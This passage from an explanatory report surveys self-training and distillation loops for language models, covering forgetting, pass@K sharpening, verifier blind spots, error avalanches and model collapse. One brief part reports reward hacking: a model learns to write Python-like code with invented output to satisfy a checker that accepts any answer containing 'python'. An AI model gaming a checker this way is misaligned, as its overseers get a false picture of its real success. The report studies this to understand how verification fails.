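The first experiment used a tiny model and made-up arithmetic problems whose difficulty could be controlled exactly. The base model learned problems with 2 to 10 steps. A copy was then trained with reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 steps, and it became the teacher for a student that started from the same base model. On problems with 11 to 14 steps, the student improved 93–96% as much as the teacher had. The teacher also improved on problems with 15 to 17 steps, which neither model had practised, but there the student improved only 76–86% as much.

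With Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion weights, the student could end up worse than it started. The researchers trained specialists on three sets of mathematics problems and distilled them back into the base model. The students kept 97% of their teachers' scores on grade-school problems and a standard set of competition problems. The table shows the results on three harder competition tests.

| Training | Change from the base model |
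|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on one dataset | −11.4 points |
| Distillation from one such specialist | −8.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning on several datasets | −15.7 points |
| Distillation from several specialists | −11.2 points |
| Distillation from the larger Qwen3-32B | −3.0 points |

Distillation caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning in each comparison, but it still caused some, which only partly supports the claim that it causes little. It also changed the weights less, by about 55% as much for single specialists. The choice of tests makes the specialists' losses look somewhat worse, because Wang and colleagues classed a test as outside the field when at least one specialist scored at or below 97% of the base model's score. That choice can't explain the last row, where the student's average score fell even though its teacher, Qwen3-32B, was better than the base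 model on the hardest tests.

A student can also learn two skills without being able to use them together. After learning from one teacher for coding and another for long documents, the student improved at both. But on questions about long pieces of code, it still scored 44%, while its teachers scored 50% and 58%. Combining coding with tool use went slightly better, with the share of real software bugs the student fixed rising from 6.6% to 8.1%, though its teacher fixed 9.8%.

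Broader training data helped a great deal. When Wang and colleagues replaced a tenth of the grade-school problems with more varied ones and used Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the student beat the base model on all five mathematics tests. On one test it scored 100%, compared with the teacher's 95%. For the two hardest tests, the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded, which is more generous than the average used in the table.

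Another remedy, called replay, mixes in prompts from other fields and uses the original base model as the teacher for those prompts. Adding coding prompts to the grade-school mathematics run raised the score on AIME 2025 by 6.7 points, to 67.5%, above both the base model and the specialist. The score on grade-school problems fell by only 0.2 points. The frozen copies in MiMo-V2.5 and *Branch and Consolidate* serve much the same purpose.

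These experiments used narrower data than a company would use. A model trained with twelve specialists and millions of varied prompts may forget less, because fewer of its abilities would fall outside the training. But a smaller trial with a 235-billion-weight model gave no evidence that size alone solves the problem.

### One pass or many

The process becomes a loop only if the merged model serves as the base for new specialists. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* proposes that a distilled student could go back through specialised reinforcement learning to produce stronger teachers, which would then improve the next student. The report presents this as a possibility, and its results cover one cycle. Some feedback between models occurs earlier, because Xiaomi's existing specialists generated the answers for the general fine-tuning that preceded the new specialists.

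DeepSeek-V4's pipeline also runs from pre-training to a finished model in one pass. It reuses the previous version's specialist training recipe, but the company's engineers carried that improvement forward. Solar Open 2 inherits only 2.3% of its weights from Solar Open 1, mostly from parts that process every input. In a test with a slightly smaller model, starting with inherited weights cut the pre-training text needed to reach a given accuracy by about 40%. The other weights started from random values, so the model had to learn most of its skills again.

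*Branch and Consolidate* uses its specialists again for the final refinement, but they are the same six, with no further training. None of these projects has therefore shown that a merged model produces better specialists than the base did. A direct test would train new specialists from both models, with the same data and computation, and compare them. The merged model would start with higher scores, but the losses that Wang and colleagues measured could put it at a disadvantage in fields that the first specialists didn't cover.

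## Whether the model gains new abilities or only uses old ones more reliably

A model that scores higher after a round of training may have learned to solve new problems, or it may just solve the same problems more often. If training only makes the model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally, each round leaves less to improve, and the gains should shrink. If training lets the model solve new problems, their solutions can become training data for harder ones.

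Making a model more reliable in this way is called sharpening. Gains compound when the improvement from one round helps the next go further. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) counts gains as compounding if they grow from round to round, or if the trained model solves more problems in its usual number of attempts than the starting model does in a very large number.

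Gains can speed up even while the model is only learning to use its existing abilities more reliably. In the game-launch experiment, the second round produced a larger gain than the first, but the final model's 42.2% success rate was still far below the 84% of descriptions that the first model could handle in 32 attempts.

### Why the test uses many attempts

Pass@K is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of K attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

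1 − (1 − p)^K.

Suppose a model's success rate on problem A rises from 2% before training to 40% afterwards, while its success rate on problem B falls from 2% to zero.

| Attempts, K | A, before | A, after | Average of A and B, before | Average of A and B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 40.0% | 2.0% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 14.9% | 98.3% | 14.9% | 49.2% |
| 64 | 72.6% | almost 100% | 72.6% | 50.0% |

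With one attempt, training appears to help greatly on both measures. With 64 attempts, the untrained model usually solves A too, so the gain on A was sharpening. On the two problems together, the trained model can never score above 50%, and the untrained model overtakes it at 35 attempts. If B had been a problem only the trained model could solve, the trained model would have stayed ahead at any number of attempts.

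A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts will still fail all 64 attempts about half the time, so a pass@64 score of zero doesn't prove inability. K also has to stay realistic, because with enough attempts even random typing would produce any solution. Pass@K is also a poor measure of usefulness. Someone without a checker can't tell which of 64 answers is right, so sharpening can be very valuable even if it adds no new ability.

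### The teacher-free study

Strozzi wanted a loop in which no improvement could come from a stronger model. In each task, which resembles a spreadsheet's autofill, the model sees two examples of a text transformation, such as full names turned into initials, and writes a short program that must also work on hidden examples. A program can easily create these tasks by applying a random transformation to names, dates or email addresses, but working out the transformation from the examples is much harder.

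The system has four parts:

1. A solver proposes eight programs for each task.
2. An exact checker runs them and discards any that fail a visible example.
3. A critic predicts which of the remaining programs will work on the hidden examples.
4. A coordinator, which is an ordinary program, keeps track of the work and decides when to stop.

The solver and critic are separate adapters on one Qwen3 model with four billion weights, and everything runs on a single consumer graphics card.

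The critic is necessary because several different programs can fit two examples. Compared with a simple choice among the programs that passed the checker, it raised the share of tasks solved by 9.1 points on average. All of that gain came from tasks where those programs disagreed on the hidden examples. On these tasks, the critic chose correctly 92.5% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the simple choice. But Strozzi used the critic only to choose final answers, not to train the solver, so the gain did not become part of the solver's weights.

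The solver itself improved by a method like STaR's. In each round, it attempted new tasks, the checker kept the programs that also worked on the hidden examples, and the next solver trained on those programs. Strozzi ran this two-round process four times. On average, the share of tasks solved in eight attempts rose by 7.2 percentage points and then 1.9 on easier tasks, and by 5.1 and then 2.8 on harder ones. Improvement on the harder tasks had seemed to speed up slightly in one run, from 3.2 points to 3.9, but the average gain across the four runs fell in the second round.

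The table compares the starting solver with the one from the second round.

| Tasks | Solver | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Starting | 46.0% | 68.0% |
| Easier | After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% |
| Harder | Starting | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| Harder | After two rounds | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The starting solver overtook the trained one at 64 attempts in all four runs, on both sets of tasks. Training had concentrated the solver's attempts on fewer solutions, even though the training data became more varied, with the number of different correct programs per solved task rising from 2.79 to 4.05.

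The study covers only one model, one toy programming language and two rounds, and the table's scores come from a single split of the examples. The starting solver had already trained on simple programs in this language, so the comparison doesn't show what the original Qwen3 model could achieve.

The exact checker may also have contributed to the result. It only accepts or rejects programs, so the solver learns nothing from a program that almost works, and nothing rewards the solver for trying unfamiliar approaches. Strozzi acknowledges that a different kind of feedback might change the result.

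### Evidence for sharpening

Strozzi expected the crossover because Yue, Chen and colleagues had found one in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, including mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

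The same thing happened within a single training run, where pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. The starting model also assigned quite high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it could have written them itself, though this check covered only two problems.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the crossover. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that each model could solve. The starting model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of its 25. Unlike reinforcement learning, distillation from a stronger teacher raised pass@K at every K.

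Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied what happens to the solutions a model stops finding during reinforcement learning. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, because a program can list every solution. During one training run, pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, but the share of all possible solutions that the model found in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%.

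After training, the model could still complete many of the solutions it had stopped finding, but it rarely started them. With openings it rarely chose, it reached a solution only 1.8% of the time on its own and 21.2% of the time when the researchers supplied the first number and operation, such as "4 ×". The earlier version reached a solution 11.3% of the time with the same help, so training had made the model better at finishing solutions while narrowing the range of openings it tried. Blending some of the earlier version's weights back in raised the share of solutions found by 37% without lowering pass@1, so the loss was partly reversible.

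The choice of starting point affects the result. Zhou and Li measured the narrowing from step 50 of training because the untrained model rarely wrote its answers in the required format. Even at 256 attempts, the final model outscored the untrained one by 38.5% to 22.8%. Comparing only those two models could lead someone to mistake learning the format for learning new mathematics.

### Problems the starting model never solved

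The best-known counterexample is ProRL, a 2025 project that ran reinforcement learning for thousands of steps on a wide range of tasks. It penalised the model for moving too far from a reference copy and reset that copy during training. According to Strozzi, the trained model had a higher pass@K than the starting model at every K and solved problems that the starting model had always failed, including graph-colouring puzzles larger than any it had trained on.

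Strozzi objects that a score of zero may only mean that the researchers tested too little. In the autofill experiment, some kinds of task looked impossible when the model was tested on only three to five of each, but it solved 5–38% of the tasks of those kinds in a larger sample.

That objection is hard to apply to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which used the same Qwen3 model as Strozzi. The researchers designed their own puzzles in a programming language they had invented, inspired by a Flash game about building robot-sorting factories. The starting model failed all 100 test puzzles, with 128 attempts at each, so its average success rate is unlikely to have been above about 0.02%. After training, it solved every puzzle.

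Ordinary GRPO produced no improvement because every attempt failed. The researchers therefore first rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. Complete solutions began to appear, though in fewer than 1% of attempts. They then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than make old abilities more reliable, at least when the model gets credit for partial success. It is less clear how far the new skills carry over to other problems. In separate tasks that involved simulating bouncing balls, trained models could handle harder versions and combine familiar skills, but usually failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

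A teacher can help where partial credit isn't available. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five models on mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered their average pass@256 by 0.5 points. The researchers then tried three rounds of a different method. In each round, the model studied a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of its ability, then went through reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points. Across the five models, 226 of the 538 cases previously unsolved in 256 attempts became solvable, while 38 solvable ones became unsolved.

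Some of that gain may not be new ability. One of the starting models, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, solved only 16.7% of the AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts, far below its normal score, possibly because it was running out of space or using the wrong format. The solutions also came from a teacher, so the experiment shows how a model can get past a limit with outside help rather than alone.

Tools may also extend what a model can learn. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as one for a film's director and then one for the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, the trained model solved 81 of 100 such questions and the starting model solved 77. The trained model solved five questions that the starting model missed,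 and missed one that the starting model solved. This is weak evidence, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time.

The comparison with fine-tuning is more convincing. A copy fine-tuned on expert demonstrations for the same training questions solved only 73. Nine questions were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only after fine-tuning, a split that would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning didn't change the total number of questions solved in mathematics, which wasn't part of the training and didn't involve the tool.

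*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a February 2026 survey, called the dispute unresolved. It suggested that reinforcement learning sharpens skills the model already has but may produce new ones near the edge of its ability. The later results mostly fit that view. They also suggest that the model needs guidance, either partial credit or a teacher's solution, before it can fully solve problems it has always failed.

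### The theory of sharpening

These experiments all used an outside source of correct answers or tests. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) asked in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* how a model could improve without any outside feedback. They argue that a model can contain good answers it rarely produces, and can recognise them by the probability it assigns to them.

For example, suppose a model starts its answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40%. After A, two endings are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 30%. After B, there is only one ending, so that complete answer has a probability of 40%. Choosing the most probable word at each step leads to A, even though the most probable complete answer starts with B. Sampling many answers and keeping the most probable one would find the answer that starts with B, and training on such answers would make the model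 give them directly.

The simplest version of the theory rewards an answer y to a question x with

r(y | x) = log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the starting model's probability for the whole answer. How many samples this takes depends on

C = average of 1 / π(y* | x),

where y* is the most probable answer. If y* has a probability of 2% on every question, C is 50, and the model needs about 50 attempts on average to produce it once. Huang and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows with C. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can sometimes avoid this cost, but only if the set of possible models has a helpful structure.

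The theory guarantees that the model will end up giving the answers it is most confident in, assuming the trained model can represent the sharpened behaviour. The theory also assumes that those answers are right. This often held in the team's tests, where choosing the most probable of 50 sampled answers generally beat choosing the most probable word at each step. But where a model is confidently wrong, the same procedure makes it wrong more often. The theory sets no limit on loops with an outside checker.

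### How close a model gets without true answers

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* measured how much a model loses by relying on its own judgement. In its puzzles, the model has to work out which characters are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. The table shows the scores of the Gemma 3 model with four billion weights.

| Training | Judged by the model itself | Judged by true answers |
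|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| One round on easy puzzles | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| Easy puzzles, then harder ones | 44.8% | 53.3% |

The paper reports a usual shortfall of 8–13 points, but the 13-point figure comes from comparing one round of self-training with two stages of training on true answers. When both methods followed the same schedule, the shortfall was 5.9 points after one round and 8.5 after two stages. True answers seem to matter most on the harder puzzles. The model also reached 53.3% when it judged itself on the easy puzzles and used true answers only for the harder ones.

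The gap between self-training and training on true answers nearly disappeared in a larger model. With 12 billion weights, the model scored 52.8% when it criticised and revised its own answers before training on them, compared with 53.6% after one round of training on true answers. The comparison slightly favours self-training, because the model trained on true answers didn't get to revise.

The smaller model's gains look like sharpening, meaning more reliable use of abilities it already had. Over three rounds of self-training on the easy puzzles, pass@1 rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, while pass@32 rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. The model did get better at checking answers. In a small test, it accepted 21 of 50 wrong answers before training and 9 of 50 after one round. Accepting fewer wrong answers makes the next training set cleaner, but it didn't noticeably increase the number of puzzles the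 model could solve.

### Where new information can come from

One objection to self-improvement is that information can't come from nowhere. The mathematical version is the data-processing inequality. Let X be the facts about the world, D the training data and Z the trained model. If Z learns about X only through D, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. When a model writes its own training data without outside help, D can't reveal more about the world than the model's weights already did.

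The inequality is correct, but many loops don't meet its conditions. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) points out that it applies only when nothing else connects the training process to X. A checker or an environment can provide such a connection. Random sampling alone can't, although it gives the checker more attempts to judge.

The inequality also doesn't account for the computation needed to reach an answer, so the result of a long calculation counts as already known to anyone who has the numbers and the rules. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the wrong measure for a learner with limited computing power. Their example is AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of board games and a learning algorithm, and learned to play better than any person. The rules and the algorithm are short enough to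 write down, so by the traditional measures the finished network contains almost no new information. They propose measuring how much structure a limited learner can extract from data, which computation can increase.

A loop can therefore gain something useful in several ways:

- **Computation.** In the shuffling experiment by Christiano and colleagues, combining two answers about four shuffles gave an answer about eight, which the model then learned to give in one step.
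- **Search.** A model may find a proof only once in a thousand attempts. A proof checker can pick it out, and training can make it easy to produce.
- **Program execution.** In Absolute Zero, Python supplied the answers to tasks that the model couldn't yet solve.

None of these can reveal the result of an experiment nobody has run or the date of an event the model has never read about. The loop has to get such facts from documents, measurements or people.

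Outside information isn't always enough to extend what a model can do. Strozzi's exact checker supplied new information with every verdict, but it could only judge the programs that the solver wrote. Sun and colleagues' test cases also judged only the model's own programs, but they distinguished partly right programs from completely wrong ones, which gave the model a way towards solutions it had never produced.

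## How factual errors compound over rounds

A loop can pass on mistakes as well as skills. Researchers use the phrase "compounding error" for several problems, which have different causes.

Mistakes can build up within a single task. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). This happens without any training, and each new attempt at the task starts without the earlier mistakes.

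When a checker accepts a wrong answer as training data, training on it makes the model more likely to repeat the error in the next round.

A model that trains on its own outputs can lose variety, even if every output is correct. A rare kind of answer may be missing from one batch, so the next model has no examples of it.

Within a single round, wrong answers seem to do more harm than lost variety. In programming experiments by Zhou and colleagues, training on wrong solutions lowered scores far more than training on fewer distinct correct ones. The harm from lost variety may take more rounds to appear.

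### Errors the checker catches and errors it misses

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, built a simple model of how wrong answers persist. Let q be the share of the solver's answers that are wrong, and β the checker's blind spot, the share of those wrong answers that it accepts. The solver's error then has a visible part d and a missed part b:

d = q(1 − β)

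b = qβ

When the checker catches an error, the loop can get a corrected answer and train on it. If each round fixes a fraction c of the visible error, then

d_next = (1 − c)·d.

The loop can't correct a missed error directly, because it treats the answer as right. Missed errors can still change in two ways. Training on corrections may improve the solver in general, which removes some missed errors too. Let γ be the amount of missed error that disappears for each unit of visible error fixed. And if the loop also trains on accepted answers, it reinforces the mistakes among them, which adds a fraction α to the missed error. Together,

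b_next = b − γ·c·d + α·b.

For example, suppose 40% of a solver's answers are wrong and the checker misses 30% of those. Visible error then starts at 28% and missed error at 12%. Suppose also that each round halves the visible error and increases the missed error by 5%, with no spillover from one to the other (γ = 0).

| Rounds completed | Visible error | Missed error | Total error | Blind spot |
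|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 12% | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 14% | 12.6% | 26.6% | 47% |
| 2 | 7% | 13.23% | 20.23% | 65% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 13.89% | 17.39% | 80% |
| 4 | 1.75% | 14.59% | 16.34% | 89% |

The solver has improved, but much less than the checker's verdicts suggest. If the checker accepts every right answer, its acceptance rate rises from 72% to 98%, while only 84% of the answers are right. The errors it misses have nearly tripled, even though the checker hasn't changed, because training has mostly removed the mistakes it could catch. Total error would be lowest after the fifth round, at 16.2%, and then rise as missed errors grew faster than the remaining errors were corrected.

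Spillover improves the outcome. If missed errors don't grow (α = 0), fixing all the visible error lowers the missed error from b to b − γd. With γ = 0.2, the solver in the example would end with an error of 12 − 0.2 × 28 = 6.4%.

The 5% growth rate is only an illustration. Rajput and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation with simple classifiers, where training reliably improved the solver. At the start, 33% of all answers were wrong but accepted. After eight rounds, this fell to 25% when the solver trained only on corrections, and to 30% when it also trained on its own accepted answers. Training on accepted answers slowed the improvement but did not reverse it. Spillover was large, with γ at about 0.83 when the solver trained only on corrections.

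The simulation supports the prediction that some error remains, but its design made this result almost certain. The checker accepted everything in one fixed region, so the loop never received corrections there. In a real loop, the kinds of mistake a checker misses can change as the solver changes.

### Measuring the blind spot

Rajput and colleagues also measured blind spots in real language models. They had a small model solve mathematics problems with known answers. A stronger model, which couldn't see those answers, checked each response and replaced it if it looked wrong.

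When GPT-4o mini checked grade-school problems, its blind spot was 12% for a Qwen2.5 solver with half a billion weights and 55% for one with 14 billion, though there was no clear trend between 7 and 32 billion. The researchers attribute the increase to stronger solvers making subtler mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, includes a similar result, in which one checker's blind spot rose from 32% to 83% as the solver got stronger.

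A better checker helped, but it rejected more right answers. On hard competition problems, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 cut the blind spot from 42% to about 5%. GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of the answers when only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected about 15% of the right ones. These mistaken rejections are expensive if every rejection triggers a call to a stronger model, but they matter less when a loop is only filtering a training set and has right answers to spare.

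In a training loop with a seven-billion-parameter solver, the error rate among answers that reached users was about 3% in each round according to GPT-4o mini's verdicts, but between 14% and 32% according to the answer key. An untrained copy of the solver had an error rate of about 13% by the answer key. The 3% estimate came from the same checker that had let the errors through, so it couldn't reveal them.

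This experiment has serious limits. The researchers trained solvers of only two sizes, 1.5 and 7 billion weights, with one run for each setup. The loop never improved either solver, whichever model supplied the corrections, and continued training eventually drove the measured error to 100%. The results therefore show that a checker can fail to detect a solver getting worse, but not how much error would remain in a loop that improves the solver.

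Checking against the answer key may also have overstated the errors. The largest solver, with 32 billion weights, was marked wrong on 67 of 300 grade-school problems, which is a lot for a model of that size. The scoring program looked for an exact match, so it may have rejected some right answers because of their format. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. If GPT-4o mini accepted such an answer, the experiment would have wrongly counted it as a missed error. Training also damaged the solvers' answer format, which could have raised the later error figures.

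This objection applies less to the results on hard competition problems, because the scoring program there recognised equivalent expressions and the stronger checkers also rejected nearly all the answers it marked wrong.

### The error avalanche

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) tracked wrong answers over repeated rounds of training, with no answer key after the initial data. They first trained a tiny model, with 14 million weights, on correctly solved problems up to a certain length. In each round after that, the model answered slightly longer problems, then trained on its answers together with the earlier data.

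Some tasks needed no filter. When the researchers wrote the digits of each sum in reverse order, the model went from adding 16-digit numbers to adding 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. This order makes addition easier because the model can carry from one digit to the next as it writes.

With the digits in their normal order, accuracy began to fall after a few rounds and then collapsed. Mistakes in the answers for one length made the model worse at the next length, so the next training set contained more mistakes. The researchers call this an error avalanche. R-Zero's labels also became less accurate as its questions got harder, though its training method was different.

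Multiplication also got worse. The model started with numbers of up to five digits. After seven rounds without a filter, it got only 13.7% of six-digit by six-digit problems right. Generating five times as much unfiltered data made the results worse.

Two filters delayed the build-up of errors without checking answers against known correct ones. The first discarded answers much shorter than the longest in the batch, because the model usually erred by leaving out digits or steps. With this filter, a model that had learned normal addition from sums of up to 10 digits stayed above 98% accuracy up to 70 digits.

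For the second filter, the researchers trained five models separately and kept an answer only if at least four of them agreed on it. On five-digit by six-digit multiplication, the models averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were right. After 31 rounds with both filters, the models multiplied numbers of up to nine digits almost perfectly.

Voting worked because the five models made different mistakes. It worked less well on longer problems when all five trained on the same self-generated data.

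The models also kept repeating their old mistakes. On 19-digit sums that a model had previously got wrong, its accuracy fell further as it kept training on its wrong answers. It could still go on to solve longer sums, apparently by treating those examples as exceptions. A wrong example in the training set can therefore do lasting local damage without causing errors to compound over later rounds.

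### Random and systematic mistakes

The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. Lee and colleagues deliberately corrupted the answers in some training sets. The model still did well when random numbers replaced up to 80% of the newest answers. Realistic mistakes, such as missing digits or digits that were off by one, did more damage. The model's own mistakes also harmed it more than random ones at the same accuracy. Systematic mistakes are more harmful because they give the model a wrong pattern to learn, while random ones largely cancel out.

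Reinforcement learning shows the same difference. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on decimal arithmetic and added faults to an otherwise perfect checker. Random faults mostly slowed learning. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, nearly all the models' answers passed after about 50 training steps. Exact answers and near misses earned the same reward, so the models stopped improving.

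In a more artificial case, the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python", and one model learned to write Python-like code with invented output. It got 0.6% of problems right, compared with 85.6% after training with an accurate checker, according to Gupta and Joshi. Early answers rarely triggered the fault, so a low error rate on a sample of them wouldn't have given much warning.

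### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes model collapse, the degradation that occurs when each model learns from text written by the one before it. Models first lose rare content. Later, their outputs become very similar to one another and bear little resemblance to the original data.

Factual errors compound mainly because every training set is finite. If one sentence in a thousand mentions a particular fact, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of leaving it out (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If the sample omits the fact, the next model cannot recover it by training on that sample alone. More information can be lost if a model is too simple to represent the data or if the training procedure fits the data imperfectly.

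The researchers tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, and repeated the process with the new text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Performance fell only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data.

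This experiment had no checker, and the later generations trained on little or none of the original text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued that developers usually add new data to what they already have. They trained a series of language models, with 9 million to 125 million weights, on short children's stories. The models got worse when each model's stories replaced the previous training set, but the error stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the original ones and all the batches generated since.

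More data didn't fully explain this. The models still got worse, though more slowly, when the training set grew by the same amount but contained only the latest model's stories.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also calculated the difference for linear regression. If the first model has an error of 1 and each round replaces all the data, every round adds another 1. If round i uses i times as much data as the first, all from the latest model, it adds about 1/i, because a larger sample has less random error. If the loop keeps all the data, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of it, and the round adds at most about 1/i². The table shows the totals.

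| Models trained | Replace all data | Larger set, all from the latest model | Keep all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

The last column cannot exceed π²/6, or about 1.64. Keeping the data therefore limits the damage, but any improvement would have to come from somewhere else, such as a checker.

The limit may not hold as well for other kinds of model. An image generator that kept all its data still got slowly worse and stopped drawing details such as glasses. The "original" children's stories were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the first dataset, rather than the value of human writing in particular.

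### When self-training removes noise and when it loses information

Training on a model's own outputs can also help, even without a checker. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) analysed this in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* for linear regression with more features than training examples. The first model learns from noisy labels. In each later round, the current model labels new inputs and the next model trains on those labels.

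Each new model picks up only part of what the last one had learned, so some noise and some real information disappear every round. After t rounds, the share of a feature's true effect that survives is

(s / (s + τ))^(t+1),

where s is how strongly the feature shows up in the data and τ is the number of features per example, minus one. Meanwhile, the error caused by the original noisy labels shrinks by a factor of 1 + τ in every round.

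For example, with two features per example, τ is 1. After three rounds, the original noise causes an eighth as much error as it did at first. A strong feature with s = 25 keeps 85% of its effect, but a weak one with s = 2 keeps 20%.

At first, losing noise can help a model more than losing information hurts it. Once most of the noise has gone, further rounds mainly remove information, and the error rises again. The best time to stop depends on how noisy the first labels were and how much the weak features matter. Wu and colleagues derived a way to estimate that point from the original noisy labels. They also saw the error fall and then rise in an image classifier trained with a moderate amount of label noise, but they didn't test language models.

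*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) tested a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights. Over five rounds, the model answered 3,000 trivia questions and trained on all its answers, right or wrong. Its accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. But on the 20% of questions where it was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. A filter that kept the model's most confident answers would therefore have let through more mistakes after the five rounds than before them.

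In principle, training on random samples of a model's own answers shouldn't push it in any direction. If p(y) is the probability of answer y, the average change that training asks for is proportional to

Σ p(y) · ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The standard loop departed from this in two ways: it trained on each answer twice, and it excluded the least likely words when generating answers. The variety of the model's word choices, measured by entropy, fell by 60% over four rounds. When the researchers removed both departures, it stayed level, though they ran that version only once.

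These changes are easy to make, but they can't remove all the narrowing from a loop with a checker. By design, such a loop trains on some answers and discards others, so the average change is no longer zero.

### Matching remedies to errors

Checking each step can keep mistakes from building up within a task. In the 20-step example, if a checker catches nine in ten mistakes and the model corrects them, the chance of finishing without an error rises from 67% to about 96%. In maze puzzles, Lee and colleagues found that checking every move produced much better training data than checking only whether the path ended in the right place.

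Exact checkers stop wrong answers from becoming training data, but they don't prevent a loss of variety. Strozzi's solver trained only on programs that had passed hidden tests, yet it still fell behind the starting model when both had 64 attempts. An exact test can also be incomplete. Gupta and Joshi report that, for 28.5% of software-repair tasks in a sample from SWE-bench Verified, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

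When no exact test exists, independent checkers can reduce the blind spot. Rajput and colleagues simulated four checkers with unrelated blind spots and rejected any answer that one of them disputed, which cut the remaining error from 25% to 14%. But Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that the errors of nine leading AI judges overlapped so much that together they were worth about two independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind may therefore achieve little.

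Keeping human data in the training set counters the loss of variety because rare material stays available in every round, but it doesn't remove wrong answers from the rest of the set. It can also make the model underconfident. This happened when Sumit and colleagues replaced half of the model's answers with reference answers, although adjusting the model's confidence scores afterwards largely corrected the problem.

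Restarting from the original weights each round, as STaR does, prevents damage from building up in the weights. Developers can delete a bad example and train again without carrying over its effects. But a restarted model will relearn any mistakes still in the data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained every model from scratch, and the models still got worse when each dataset replaced the last. Rajput and colleagues also restarted from the original model each round, and their solvers still collapsed.

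Audits with hidden answers measure the errors that a checker misses. The team sets aside problems whose correct answers it knows and keeps those answers out of the solver's training and hidden from the checker. A fairly small audit can expose a large gap between the reported and true error rates. If the true rate is 16%, a random sample of 300 problems will usually put it within about four percentage points, which is enough to contradict a checker that reports 2%. Reducing that margin to two points takes about 1,300 problems.

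An audit finds errors but doesn't fix them, and training on its corrections may help only a little. In the simulation, checking a random 40% of answers against the truth and training on the corrections reduced the remaining error only from 25% to 22%, because most of the checked answers were in areas where the checker already worked well. Problems used for training can no longer serve as hidden tests. Even choosing the best round by its audit score makes that score slightly too optimistic, so the final model needs to be tested on a fresh set of problems.

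## How behaviour and values drift over rounds

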